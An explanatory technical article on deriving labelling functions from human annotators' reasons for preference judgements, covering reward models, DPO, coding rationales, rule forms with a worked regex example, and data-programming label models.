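# Labelling functions for human preference data: turning annotators' reasons into rules

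## Preference labels, annotators' reasons and labelling functions

Developers of language models improve them partly by asking people which of two responses is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known technique of this kind, uses many thousands of these choices as a training signal. The choices are expensive to collect and don't show why people made them. One proposed remedy is to ask annotators for their reasons, rewrite the reasons as small programs called labelling functions, and use the programs to label pairs of responses that nobody has read.

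In the full procedure, people give reasons, the reasons become rules, and the labels from those rules train a model. Few studies test all three steps together. Most of the evidence covers one or two of them, and much of it comes from tasks simpler than judging a chatbot's answers.

### Preference pairs and how models learn from them

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one of which an annotator has marked as better. The annotator usually sees the responses side by side and records the choice on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Much of that detail never reaches the model. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online book on RLHF, notes that Anthropic's early work offered annotators eight grades of preference but reduced the answer to a binary signal for training. The preferred response may still be bad, since the annotator only judged it better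 than the other one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that people make these judgements under time pressure and particular instructions, and that two reasonable annotators may disagree.

Developers use the pairs in one of two ways. The older way is to train a reward model, a separate model that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. The usual recipe, the Bradley–Terry model, converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

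$$P(y^+ \text{ beats } y^-) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y^+$ the preferred response, $y^-$ the rejected one, $r$ the score, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce responses that score well.

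Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the reward model. It keeps a frozen copy of the language model as a reference and trains the live model on the pairs directly. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, write the quantity that training minimises, averaged over pairs, as $-\log \sigma(\beta\Delta)$, with

$$\Delta = \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}$$

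where $\pi$ is the live model's probability for a response and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the frozen copy's. The first term measures how much likelier the preferred response has become since training began, and the second does the same for the rejected one. Training widens the gap between them, while $\beta$ controls how far the live model may drift from the copy. Both methods, in these standard forms, need to know only which response won.

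### What the comparisons cost

Banerjee and colleagues estimate that a human-labelled pair costs about $1.30. They divided a reported crowdwork bill of at least $60,000 by the number of samples it bought, so the figure covers only annotators' labour. A team that buys from a data vendor pays for much more than labour. Lambert says a smaller contract costs about $500,000 over six weeks, and expects the buyer to discard a larger share of the early batches because of quality problems. Buyer and vendor must first agree on long written instructions, and annotators for subjects such as mathematics or coding must be booked weeks ahead.

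Preference pairs also become outdated. According to Lambert, developers want comparisons between responses from the model in training, or a closely related model, so they need new comparisons for a new model. Rerunning a rule on the new responses costs almost nothing, which is arguably a large part of the appeal of rules.

Language models are another alternative to rules, besides human annotators. In Banerjee and colleagues' pipeline, one language model wrote the responses and another judged them, at a total cost of one to two cents a pair. A few hundred dollars' worth of this synthetic data was enough for high win rates. Human data matched it on helpfulness only with a budget roughly a hundred times larger, and did not match it on summarisation at any budget they tried. The case for rules therefore can't rest on price alone. It also rests on people being able to read a rule, argue with it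 and change it. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) makes use of this. A language model assigns predefined attributes to each prompt and response, and explicit rules compute the preference from the stored attributes, so anyone can later recompute the label without calling the model again.

### From one bit to a reason

A choice between two responses conveys at most one bit of information, and usually less because people are inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use stored information about a user, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, with their earlier answers hidden. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. If each participant had a settled preference and misreported it equally often in both sessions, that level of agreement would imply that one label in five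 was wrong, and a label with that error rate conveys only about 0.28 bits. This is a rough estimate, because the sample is small and responses that differ mainly in how they use personal details may be harder to tell apart than most.

A preference label doesn't record why the annotator preferred a response, and two responses differ in many ways at once. One may be longer, warmer and better laid out but get a date wrong. The label doesn't show which difference led to the choice, so it takes many pairs to train a model to identify it. A rationale, which is an annotator's stated reason for a preference or rating, narrows the possibilities to one or two features.

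Suppose an annotator compares two responses to a question about how much protein an adult needs each day. One recommends a varied diet and says that needs differ. The other gives 0.8 grams per kilogram of body weight and works out the total for a 70-kilogram person. The annotator prefers the second and writes, "It gives actual figures." The preference label covers only this pair, but the reason suggests a rule that can be run on every pair in a dataset. The rule counts the numbers in each response, votes for the response with more of them, and casts no vote if the counts are equal or nearly so.

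A labelling function is a rule written as a small program that votes for one response in a pair or abstains. It abstains when the rule does not apply or when the difference between the responses is too small to mean much. Coverage is the share of pairs on which the function votes. Accuracy is the share of those votes that agree with the human label, so abstentions do not lower it. There is often a trade-off between the two, because a stricter threshold leaves fewer votes but may make them more accurate.

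Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models*, tested this rule on four sets of response pairs. They found it by comparing chosen with rejected responses, but the annotator's remark about figures would lead to the same program. Two of the sets have human judgements. The other two are versions of UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 rated the responses, so "accuracy" there means agreement with GPT-4.

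| Pairs | Who judged them | Coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | 6.99% | 53.31% |
| MT-Bench | Mostly graduate students | 63.47% | 63.50% |
| UltraFeedback, original overall scores | GPT-4 | 62.75% | 61.43% |
| UltraFeedback, recalculated scores | GPT-4 | 50.61% | 71.70% |

HH-RLHF holds about 169,000 pairs. If the rule behaved throughout as it did on the sample, it would cast about 11,800 votes, of which about 5,500 would go against the annotator. On the recalculated UltraFeedback scores, with about 64,000 pairs, it would cast about 32,000 votes and get 9,000 of them wrong. A single reason can therefore yield thousands of labels, but their accuracy depends heavily on the data, and on HH-RLHF it is little better than chance. The errors are also awkward because they are systematic. Unlike a tired annotator, who slips occasionally, a rule that counts numbers goes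 wrong wherever the extra numbers are padding or false.

One rule is seldom enough, and several rules will conflict. A second annotator might have preferred the warmer response, and a rule for warmth could vote against the rule for figures on the same pair. A label model is a statistical model that estimates how reliable each labelling function is and combines their votes into one probability per pair. The result is a weak label, which the rules and the label model assign to a pair no person has judged. Weak supervision means training on cheap, noisy labels like these, either instead of human labels or alongside them.

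Merging the rules' votes does not add knowledge that none of the rules contain. Hauptvogel and colleagues describe a prompt asking for the year Nebraska joined the union. One answer was the correct year, "1867", and the other was "What year?" The annotator preferred "1867", but the label model marked "What year?" as better because none of the rules checked facts.

### Where the idea came from

Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, used annotators' reasons to train a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. One of the researchers highlighted the phrases that supported the verdict in each of 1,800 reviews, averaging between eight and nine phrases per review. They then made copies of each training review, each with one highlighted phrase deleted, and required the classifier to label the copies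 with less confidence than the original. With 1,600 training reviews, this raised accuracy on unseen reviews from 88.5% to 92.2%. Using highlights on only half of the training reviews gave 91.7%, which suggests that a project need not collect reasons for every item.

The highlighting roughly doubled the working time of three of the four annotators they timed, and more than quadrupled that of the fourth. Spoken reasons take even longer to collect. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), 32 trained annotators compared chatbot responses and then talked through their decisions while watching a replay, which took about five times as long per item as the choice itself. When a language model had to predict the same person's other choices from a few examples, adding the spoken reasons to the examples raised its accuracy from 50.1% to 53.7% on helpfulness and from 48.9% to 50.5% on harmlessness,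 where guessing among the three options would give 33%. These gains are small for the time required. A rule that labels thousands of pairs could justify that time more easily, provided its votes are accurate enough.

Zaidan and colleagues kept each reason attached to the text it came from. In *Modeling Annotators*, Zaidan and Eisner (2008) considered hand-written rules as an alternative, but thought they demanded more analytical skill from annotators. They also cited a comparison by Ngai and Yarowsky (2000) in which writing rules took more time than labelling well-chosen examples. They also worried about asking people to name features that matter everywhere, because a feature has no well-defined worth by itself. This applies equally to preference rules, since figures improve an answer about protein but do nothing for a letter of condolence. The 2007 data contain phrases that one annotator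 highlighted as praise and another as grounds for a negative verdict, including a remark that a film comes together despite "its numerous flaws".

A separate line of work used existing databases instead of annotators to label training text. In *Distant supervision for relation extraction without labeled data*, Mintz, Bills and colleagues (2009) trained a program to find facts in text, such as which country a city is in. They took 1.8 million known facts from Freebase, a public database, and treated any Wikipedia sentence that mentioned both halves of a known fact as a probable statement of it. This method, called distant supervision, works well for "Richmond, the capital of Virginia" but badly for a sentence about the Edict of Nantes and the Protestants of France, which mentions a city and its country without saying that one contains the other. With enough text, the correctly labelled sentences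 outweighed the others, and the system extracted 10,000 facts with a precision of 67.6%, meaning that about two in three were correct.

*Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016) generalised this method. Users write labelling functions instead of labelling examples, and each function may be wrong, abstain or contradict the others. A database lookup like the one Mintz and colleagues used becomes one of several labelling functions. For example, to find sentences stating that a gene causes a disease, a user might combine an accurate lookup that rarely applies with a crude word pattern that applies often but makes more errors. The label model then learns how much weight to give each function, largely from how the functions agree and disagree on unlabelled text. On similar tasks in genomics, pharmacogenomics and news, the method beat a distant-supervision baseline by an average of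 2.34 points on the F1 score, a measure that balances missed facts against false ones.

This made rules the unit of annotation, but for users who wrote accurate ones. Ratner and colleagues illustrate their theory with functions that are 80% to 90% accurate, which they say roughly matches their experience. None of the rules that Hauptvogel and colleagues wrote for HH-RLHF was more than 60% accurate. People can say which words signal that a gene causes a disease much more exactly than they can say what makes one answer better than another.

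Language models now write some labelling functions. *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation* (2026) prompts a language model to write executable rules about surface cues such as words, and adds functions that use statistical patterns across a whole collection or a pretrained model's representation of meaning.

### Which links the evidence tests

Studies of preference data tend to leave out a step in the process of turning annotators' reasons into rules and using those rules to train a model. Hauptvogel and colleagues use rules to train a reward model, but their rules came from correlations in the data and from text patterns that GPT-4 proposed. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* also starts with explicit rules, not annotators' reasons, and ends with a model trained with DPO. *Causally Robust Reward Learning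 from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) starts with users' reasons and ends with a learned reward, but it gives the reasons directly to the learner without turning them into rules.

The rest of the evidence has to come from other sources. Mathematical results establish when merged rules can replace hand labels, but they rely on assumptions about the rules' errors that preference data may not meet. Experiments on text classification allow the cleanest comparison between explaining and labelling, because whether a sentence states a given fact is a more definite question than which of two replies is better. Company reports show that rules work inside a real product, but seldom show which part of the system is responsible. Audits of preference data can expose a spurious criterion, meaning a feature that accompanies preferred responses in one dataset but doesn't make them better. Agreement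 with the human labels will not expose it, because a rule built on such a feature can score well on the data it came from. Only studies of the annotators themselves can test whether the reasons people give are the ones that led to their choices. He and colleagues concede that their participants' explanations, given after the choice, may partly rationalise it.

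## How a stated reason becomes a rule

Even if annotators report their reasons accurately, a comment like "it felt more complete" needs a lot of work to become a program. To turn such comments into rules, a team collects free-text reasons, groups them under a limited number of codes and chooses a form of rule for each code. It then writes the rule, decides when it should abstain, tests it on pairs that people have labelled, and revises or drops it. Software can parse some explanations into rules, and language models can write rules, but these methods involve much the same decisions.

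### Collecting the reasons

Annotators usually give their reasons in a text box next to the preference scale. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2024) asked three to five annotators to compare each pair of responses and explain their choice, and the explanations averaged about 100 words. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) asked for only 10 to 50 words and covered more than 40,000 pairs, so collecting reasons on a large scale is feasible.

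Not every explanation is usable. In the 2024 data, most annotators included a statement that one response was better, but only about half of those statements contained the word "because". In 7.6% of the explanations, annotators never said which response was better, and some only listed the strengths and weaknesses of each. Wang and colleagues discarded these explanations, and a rule writer would probably have to do the same, because they need to know which response a feature counted for.

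Instructions also influence the reasons people write. The same annotators were told to put instruction-following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity, and to prefer the shorter response if all else was equal. Someone who writes "both are right, but this one is shorter" may be repeating the developer's criterion. In *HEART* (2026), a comparison of human and AI replies in emotional-support conversations, the judges explained their choices without seeing the researchers' rubric. Reasons collected this way are more likely to be people's own, though they may be harder to sort.

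Instead of writing free text, annotators can fill in blanks in a template. Templates are easier to convert into rules, but they limit people to the kinds of reasons the designers expected. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier studies used both formats. Its 26 experts gave reasons covering 514 code samples, but only where they slightly preferred one of two solutions. This restriction saves experts' time.

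### Grouping the reasons under codes

In qualitative research, a code is a short label for an idea that recurs in a set of texts. "It gives actual figures", "much more specific" and "I liked that it did the sum for me" could all go under the code "specific figures". A codebook lists and defines the codes so that different coders can apply them in the same way. *The human-authorship halo* (2025), a study of how people and language models judge literary style, uses a codebook that also requires coders to record whether each criterion counted for or against each version, and to copy out a phrase or two as evidence. Someone writing preference rules needs the same details.

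Language models now do some of this work. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) showed people advice from three AI advisers on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation. Participants chose a favourite adviser and explained why in free text. Claude Opus 5.5 read the 95 explanations in the analysis and wrote a codebook of 14 codes. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.5 then applied the codebook independently, without knowing which adviser each person had chosen. A code counted if at least two of the three models assigned it, and explanations received an average of 1.75 codes each.

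Park and colleagues measured the models' agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{\bar P - \bar P_e}{1 - \bar P_e}$$

Here $\bar P$ is the average share of coder pairs that agree, and $\bar P_e$ is the share that would agree if the coders assigned codes at random, at the same overall rates. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. It was 0.96 for all the codes pooled, and at least 0.93 for every code except "general quality", where it was 0.67.

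These figures show that the models applied the codebook consistently, but not that people would apply it the same way, because all three coders were language models and one of them had written the codebook. Agreement was much lower in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026), which coded 1,500 people's descriptions of how an AI should behave. On a tenth of the answers, kappa was 0.49 between two human coders and 0.55 between a human and a language model. The codebook had about 50 codes and distinguished values that people wanted from values they rejected, so the task was harder and the figures are not directly comparable. The model also assigned codes more liberally than the human coder.

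The same researchers first tried letting a language model build its own codebook as it read. The codes were coherent at first but became too broad or redundant as the number of answers grew. One precaution is to draw up the codes from a sample. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), a language model derived initial codes from 150 of 750 explanations, then coded the full set in batches of 50.

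A code with high agreement cannot always become a rule. The most frequent code in Park and colleagues' data was "aligns with my views", which covered 31 of the 95 explanations. The models agreed almost perfectly on where it applied, but whether advice matches a person's views depends on the person, so a program that reads only the response cannot detect it. "General quality" is also hard to turn into a rule, because if someone writes that a response was just better, there is no feature to look for. "Balanced / fair" (18 explanations) and "warm / empathetic" (17) are more promising.

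A single code may also need several rules. In Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's data, 49% of people asked for truthfulness, but some wanted cited sources, some wanted expert consensus, and some wanted facts that others find unwelcome. Many wanted the AI to admit when it was unsure. A rule that counts citations would suit only some of these people.

Even a good codebook leaves out much of how options differ. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) had a language model write reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, and condensed the reasons into 10 or 15 named qualities. They measured the differences between options using the vectors (lists of numbers) that a language model computes to represent texts. The qualities captured 14% to 17% of the variance in these differences for moral dilemmas, films and wines, but only 6% for chatbot responses. Much of the remainder may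 not matter to readers, but chatbot responses seem to differ in more ways than a short list of qualities can describe.

### Choosing a form of rule

*Programmatically scaling human preferences and alignment in GenAI* (Tran, 2024) is probably the most varied public list of preference rules. It is a set of slides from January 2024 by Hoang Tran, a research scientist at Snorkel AI, which sells software for writing labelling functions and merging their votes. Tran divides the functions into text patterns, prompts to language models, and external models and metrics. Dividing them into five forms makes their costs and uses easier to compare.

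A rule can check a response against a word list or a regular expression, which describes a pattern of characters. The rules suggested in the slides favour responses that are laid out as lists or say thank you, and mark down those with sensitive words. Such rules are quick and exact, but they miss paraphrases. Wang and colleagues searched their annotators' explanations for keywords related to correctness, such as "accurate" and "wrong", and found them in 12.9%. They also had a language model check each explanation, and it classified 61.4% as discussing correctness. For helpfulness, the figures were 11.0% and 77.5%. The model may have overcounted, but the keywords clearly missed many explanations.

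A pattern that finds a reason in an explanation is different from one that finds the corresponding feature in a response. *Measuring how changes in code readability attributes affect code quality evaluation* (2025) uses a set of regular expressions for each theme to find that theme in language models' comments on software. These expressions could not label the software itself. Similarly, a pattern that looks for the word "condescending" in annotators' explanations would miss most condescending responses, because they seldom contain that word.

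A numeric threshold suits reasons about quantity, as in the protein example, where the rule counts figures. The slides also suggest checking whether a response mentions the company's name a minimum number of times, or whether too high a proportion of its words are adjectives. The adjective check could represent the complaint that a response is flowery.

An external metric is a score from an existing tool. The slides mention toxicity, sentiment and perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a language model finds a text. For the reason "easier to follow", Hauptvogel and colleagues offer a candidate in the Flesch Reading Ease score:

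$$206.835 - 1.015\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

Higher scores mean easier text. The formula rewards short words and short sentences, so a muddled explanation in plain words would still score well.

No suitable tool exists for some of the reasons annotators give. Some of the people in Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's study objected to condescension, which depends on tone more than on particular words. "As you probably know" can be polite or patronising. A team could collect similar numbers of responses that annotators did and did not call condescending, turn each response into a vector, and train a small classifier to separate the two groups. The classifier's probability is then the score. The team would need to choose the examples carefully, because if most of the condescending responses were answers to beginners' programming questions,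 the classifier might learn to detect programming questions instead.

The last form is a prompt to a language model, such as "Does this response talk down to the reader?" A prompt can express almost any reason people can put into words. The slides recommend it for general qualities such as safety and helpfulness, and for checking that a conversation follows a prescribed workflow.

| Form of rule | Cost | Transparency | Reasons it can express |
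|---|---|---|---|
| Regular expression or word list | Almost nothing to run | Anyone can see which words caused the vote | Set phrases, layout, banned words |
| Numeric threshold | Almost nothing to run | The count and the threshold are both visible | Length, number of figures, repetition |
| External metric | Low | Good for a published formula, poor if the metric is itself a trained model | Readability, toxicity, sentiment |
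| Small classifier | Low to run, but someone must label examples | A vote is hard to trace to particular words | Tone, such as warmth or condescension |
| Prompt to a language model | A model call for every response or pair | People can read the question, but not how the model reached its answer | Almost any, including reasons that depend on the user's request |

The cost of prompting a model to label data is a weaker argument for rules than it used to be. In *Refining Labeling Functions with Limited Labeled Data*, Li, Gilad and colleagues (2025) compared rules with direct labelling by GPT-4o on texts such as product reviews. GPT-4o was the most accurate on six of seven datasets, but they judged the $254.42 cost prohibitive. Many teams would disagree, and GPT-4o is now an old model. The other argument for rules, that people can read and correct them, has held up better.

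### From a score to a vote

Most of these forms produce a score for one response, while a labelling function has to vote on a pair. Many of the functions in Tran's slides were written to sort single responses into high and low quality. To adapt such a function, let $g(y)$ be the score of response $y$, with higher scores for better responses, and let $t$ be a threshold of zero or more. The vote on the pair $(y_1, y_2)$ is then

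$$v(y_1,y_2)=\begin{cases}\text{first} & \text{if } g(y_1)-g(y_2)>t\\ \text{second} & \text{if } g(y_1)-g(y_2)<-t\\ \text{abstain} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In the protein example, $g$ counts the numbers in a response. The first response has none, and the second has three: 0.8 grams, 70 kilograms and a total of 56 grams. The difference is −3, so with $t=1$ the rule votes for the second response. If the feature is a fault, such as condescension, $g$ is the negative of its score.

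The formula picks the same winner whichever response comes first. Human annotators are slightly less even-handed. In Wang and colleagues' data, they preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, although stronger models may have written more of the second responses. A language model prompted with both responses can also be swayed by their order. A simple safeguard is to run the prompt in both orders and abstain if the answers conflict. Such prompts can also allow for ties. Wojtowicz and colleagues let the model call the difference "negligible", which has much the same effect as a threshold.

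The threshold determines how often the rule abstains. Hauptvogel and colleagues looked for the ranges in which each feature had a stronger or weaker link with preference, and made their rules abstain beyond those cutoffs. They chose not to have a program search for the thresholds that gave the best coverage and accuracy on their sample, because they wanted rules that would also work on new data.

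### A worked example

One of the faults in Tran's slides is a response that immediately answers a question with a question. An annotator might put it as "it answered my question with a question". The slides also recommend preferring responses with follow-up questions, so a rule can't simply penalise every question mark. The position of the question matters, and a pattern for the opening sentence takes that into account:

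`^[^.!?]*\?`

The `^` marks the start of the response. The part in square brackets, with its asterisk, matches any run of characters other than a full stop, exclamation mark or question mark, and `\?` matches a question mark. The pattern therefore matches any response whose first sentence-ending mark is a question mark. If $g$ is −1 when the pattern matches and 0 when it doesn't, and $t=0.5$, the rule votes against a response that opens with a question when the other response does not.

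The ten pairs below are invented. The rule doesn't use the prompts, so the table leaves them out.

| Pair | First response | Second response | Annotator preferred | Rule's vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Have you looked it up? | Boil it for nine minutes. | Second | Second (right) |
| 2 | The shop closes at six. | Why do you want to know? | First | First (right) |
| 3 | What do you think it means? | It means "out of print". | Second | Second (right) |
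| 4 | Want a quick fix? Restart the router. | Routers lose their connection for many reasons. | First | Second (wrong) |
| 5 | Sure! What do you mean? | Press Ctrl and Z to undo it. | Second | Abstains |
| 6 | Is it for you? | Which size do you need? | Second | Abstains |
| 7–10 | A statement | A statement | Varies | Abstains |

The rule votes on four of the ten pairs and is right on three, so its coverage is 40% and its accuracy 75%. Pair 4 is a false positive because the response "Want a quick fix? Restart the router" opens with a question but answers the user straight away. Pair 5 is a miss because the exclamation mark after "Sure" ends the first sentence before the question begins.

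Four votes are far too few to judge a rule. If they were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for the true accuracy would run from about 19% to 99%. To narrow the interval to five percentage points either side of 75%, the team would need about 290 votes. That would take about 720 labelled pairs for a rule that votes on 40% of pairs, and about 29,000 for a rule that votes on 1%.

### Revising or dropping the rule

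Both errors in the example are easy to correct. The pattern can require that the response contain nothing after the question, and it can allow for a short opening such as "Sure!":

`^((Sure|Of course)[.!]\s+)?[^.!?]*\?$`

The new rule abstains on pair 4 and votes correctly on pair 5, so its accuracy on the ten pairs rises to 100% with coverage unchanged. This is very weak evidence that the rule works, because those same pairs prompted the changes. The revised rule needs a test on fresh pairs, where it may make new mistakes. For example, it would miss "What do you mean? The screen or the keyboard?", which the original pattern would have caught.

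Li and colleagues automated this kind of repair. In one of their examples, a rule marks a product review as positive if it contains "star" or "stars". That works for "five stars" but not for "one star", so their program makes the rule return "negative" if the review also contains "one". The program first finds the smallest set of changes to the rules' outputs that would make them accurate enough on a few labelled examples. It then looks for conditions to add that best separate the examples a rule got right from those it got wrong. On eight of nine datasets, the repaired rules produced more accurate labels.

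Li and colleagues recommend requiring each rule to be right on about 70% of its votes. None of the rules that Hauptvogel and colleagues wrote for HH-RLHF would meet that standard. Repairing rules also makes them more complicated. With 40 labelled examples, the repaired rules for sorting news articles had an average of 28 conditions and outcomes, up from 16 with 20 examples. Li and colleagues see no sign of overfitting, but an annotator would find a rule of that size much harder to check or dispute.

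A test can also show that a stated reason predicts the opposite preference. About a fifth of the people in Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's study wanted an AI that is easy to understand, and most of them meant accessible or concise language. Yet in all four of Hauptvogel and colleagues' datasets, the preferred responses were on average harder to read by the Flesch formula. A rule that marked the easier text as preferred would probably disagree with the labels more often than it agreed. The team could reverse the rule, but it would then encode a correlation that no annotator gave as a reason. It would be better to first check whether something else, such as extra detail, explains the result.

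Sometimes it is right to drop a rule even though the data support it. Hauptvogel and colleagues expected obscene and harmful words to be more common in rejected responses, and in HH-RLHF they were. But in UltraFeedback with recalculated scores, the preferred responses contained 101 words from the list of obscenities and the rejected ones contained 70. A rule that favoured obscenity would have matched those labels slightly better than chance. The researchers left it out because they did not believe the pattern would hold for new data.

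Low coverage is another reason to drop a rule. In *An Approach for Auto Generation of Labeling Functions for Software Engineering Chatbots*, Alor, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024) generated rules that sort questions to a software chatbot by what the user wants, then removed the redundant and ineffective ones. Rules with high coverage scored up to 88.3% on a measure of labelling quality where chance is 50%, while those with low coverage scored 50.5%. Alor and colleagues still caution against selecting rules for coverage alone.

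### The context that the rule drops

The most serious problem with the question rule is that the annotator objected to a question in reply to one prompt, but the rule applies that objection to every prompt. Changing the pattern cannot fix this. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) gives an example where asking is right. A user wants to know where the City-County Building is, and the assistant asks which city they mean. Several cities could have a building with that name, so a direct answer would be a guess, but the question rule would vote for it over the question.

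In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026), a clarifying question is the ideal response when a direct answer would have been wrong, the clarifying question is relevant, the user can answer it, the model could not answer correctly without that information, and the model knows the answer once the user's question is clear. Apart from relevance, almost none of these conditions can be checked from the wording of the clarifying question. Some can't be checked from the pair of responses either, because they depend on what happens next. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) therefore continues the conversation with a simulated user, who replies to the clarifying question, and bases the preference on whether the user ends up with the expected answer. If asking and answering directly do equally well, the direct answer is preferred.

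The timing of a question also matters. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) estimates users' dissatisfaction with a conversation, counting both wrong assumptions and unnecessary questions. It divides the penalty for an irrelevant question by $\kappa^{n}$, where $n$ is the number of ambiguities still unresolved and $\kappa$ (unrelated to the measure of agreement) is between 2 and 3. With $\kappa=2$, an irrelevant question incurs an eighth of the full penalty when three ambiguities are unresolved, and the full penalty once the user has cleared up all three. The question rule applies the same penalty in both cases.

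Asking a question is a strength in some settings. *HEART* codes judges' reasons in emotional-support conversations with phrases such as "asks for one concrete detail". Some of the people in Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's study wanted an AI to ask clarifying questions, and many attached conditions to their wishes, such as "unless explicitly requested by the user". *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that language models can recognise ambiguous questions but rarely ask for clarification. If the question rule drops people's conditions, training on its votes could make models ask even less often.

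The remedy is to put some of the context back. Tran's slides describe a model that sorts prompts by type of task, so that rules about length apply to summaries and rules about conversation apply to chat. The question rule could likewise abstain whenever the prompt is ambiguous, which would reduce its coverage. Since language models can recognise ambiguity, one could be prompted to check for it. But *Knowing but Not Showing* also reports that models and people recognise different kinds of ambiguity, so this check would need to be tested separately against human judgements.

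## Theory: combining rules that disagree

A rule that abstains outside its proper context leaves more pairs to other rules, and those rules will often conflict. Suppose a team has three rules. The correctness rule uses a language model to judge which response has fewer factual errors. The figures rule counts numbers, and the list rule votes for the response with more bullet points. On one pair, the correctness rule votes for the first response and the other two vote for the second. Nobody has read the pair, so the team must infer the label from the votes alone.

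### Majority vote and its weakness

The simplest method is to follow the majority, which here favours the second response. How well this works depends on how accurate the rules are. Suppose the correctness rule is right on 80% of pairs, the figures rule on 70% and the list rule on 60%. Suppose also that the rules never abstain and that their errors are independent. The majority is then right on 78.8% of pairs, slightly less often than the correctness rule alone.

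The loss grows when poor rules outnumber good ones. If four rules that guess at random join one that is right 90% of the time, a majority vote of the five is right on only 65% of pairs. Shin, Li and colleagues warn in *Universalizing Weak Supervision* (2021) that equal weights can obscure the only useful source in this way.

Majority vote has the advantage of not relying on a model of the rules. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) compares it with the 1979 Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each worker's error rates from the votes. When some workers are experts on only one type of item, Dawid–Skene gives them most of the weight and mislabels the other type, while majority vote still performs well. Preference rules, such as the figures rule, may often be specialised in the same way.

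If the team knew each rule's accuracy $p_i$, it could do better with a weighted vote. *A Streaming Algorithm for Crowdsourced Data Classification* (2016) proves that the best weights for independent voters are the log-odds of being right, $\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$, and that a voter who abstains should have zero weight. The weights in the example are 1.39 for the correctness rule, 0.85 for the figures rule and 0.41 for the list rule. The last two add up to 1.25, so the correctness rule should win even when both others oppose it.

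### Data programming

The difficulty is that the team doesn't know the accuracies. Data programming, the method of Ratner and colleagues, estimates them from the votes. It starts with a table that has a row for each pair and a column for each rule. An entry is +1 if the rule votes for the first response, −1 if it votes for the second and 0 if it abstains. The true label $Y$, also +1 or −1, is hidden. In the basic model, rule $i$ votes with probability $\beta_i$ (its coverage) and is right with probability $\alpha_i$ when it votes (its accuracy). The probability of a row of votes $\Lambda$ together with a label is

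$$P(\Lambda, Y)=\frac12\prod_{i=1}^{m} f_i,\qquad f_i=\begin{cases}\beta_i\alpha_i & \text{if rule } i \text{ is right}\\ \beta_i(1-\alpha_i) & \text{if it is wrong}\\ 1-\beta_i & \text{if it abstains}\end{cases}$$

where $m$ is the number of rules. The product expresses the main assumption, which is that the rules are independent once the label is fixed. Knowing that the figures rule is wrong on a pair must not make it any likelier that the list rule is wrong too. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) suggests that this may be nearly true of advisers who have not communicated, or of algorithms built on different design principles.

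Since $Y$ is hidden, Ratner and colleagues sum each row's probability over both possible labels, then search for the accuracies and coverages that make the whole table most probable. Rules that often agree with the others get higher estimated accuracies than rules that conflict with them. *Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations* (2018) merges rules derived from people's written explanations in the same way. The approach is still in use. For example, *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation* relies on the label model in Snorkel, the software that grew out of this work.

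Training can account for how certain each weak label is. Ratner and colleagues average the training loss over the two possible labels, weighted by their probabilities. In a Bradley–Terry reward model, a weak label giving one response a 93% chance of being preferred would push the two scores about 2.6 points apart, compared with about 0.1 for a 53% chance.

### What the guarantee requires

Ratner and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, data programming learns as efficiently as hand labelling in one respect. Halving the error takes roughly four times as many examples either way, but here the examples can be unlabelled and the number of rules can stay fixed. In a simplified version of the theorem, for at least 2,000 rules, the number of unlabelled examples must satisfy

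$$|S| \ge \frac{356}{\epsilon^2}\log\left(\frac{m}{3\epsilon}\right)$$

The average squared error in the estimated accuracies is then at most $\epsilon^2$. The theorem also bounds how much worse the trained model, a linear classifier, can be than the best possible one. With 2,000 rules, learning accuracies to within about one percentage point would take about 40 million examples. This bound is very conservative. The experiments produced useful systems with 7 to 146 rules and training sets of 129,000 to about two million examples.

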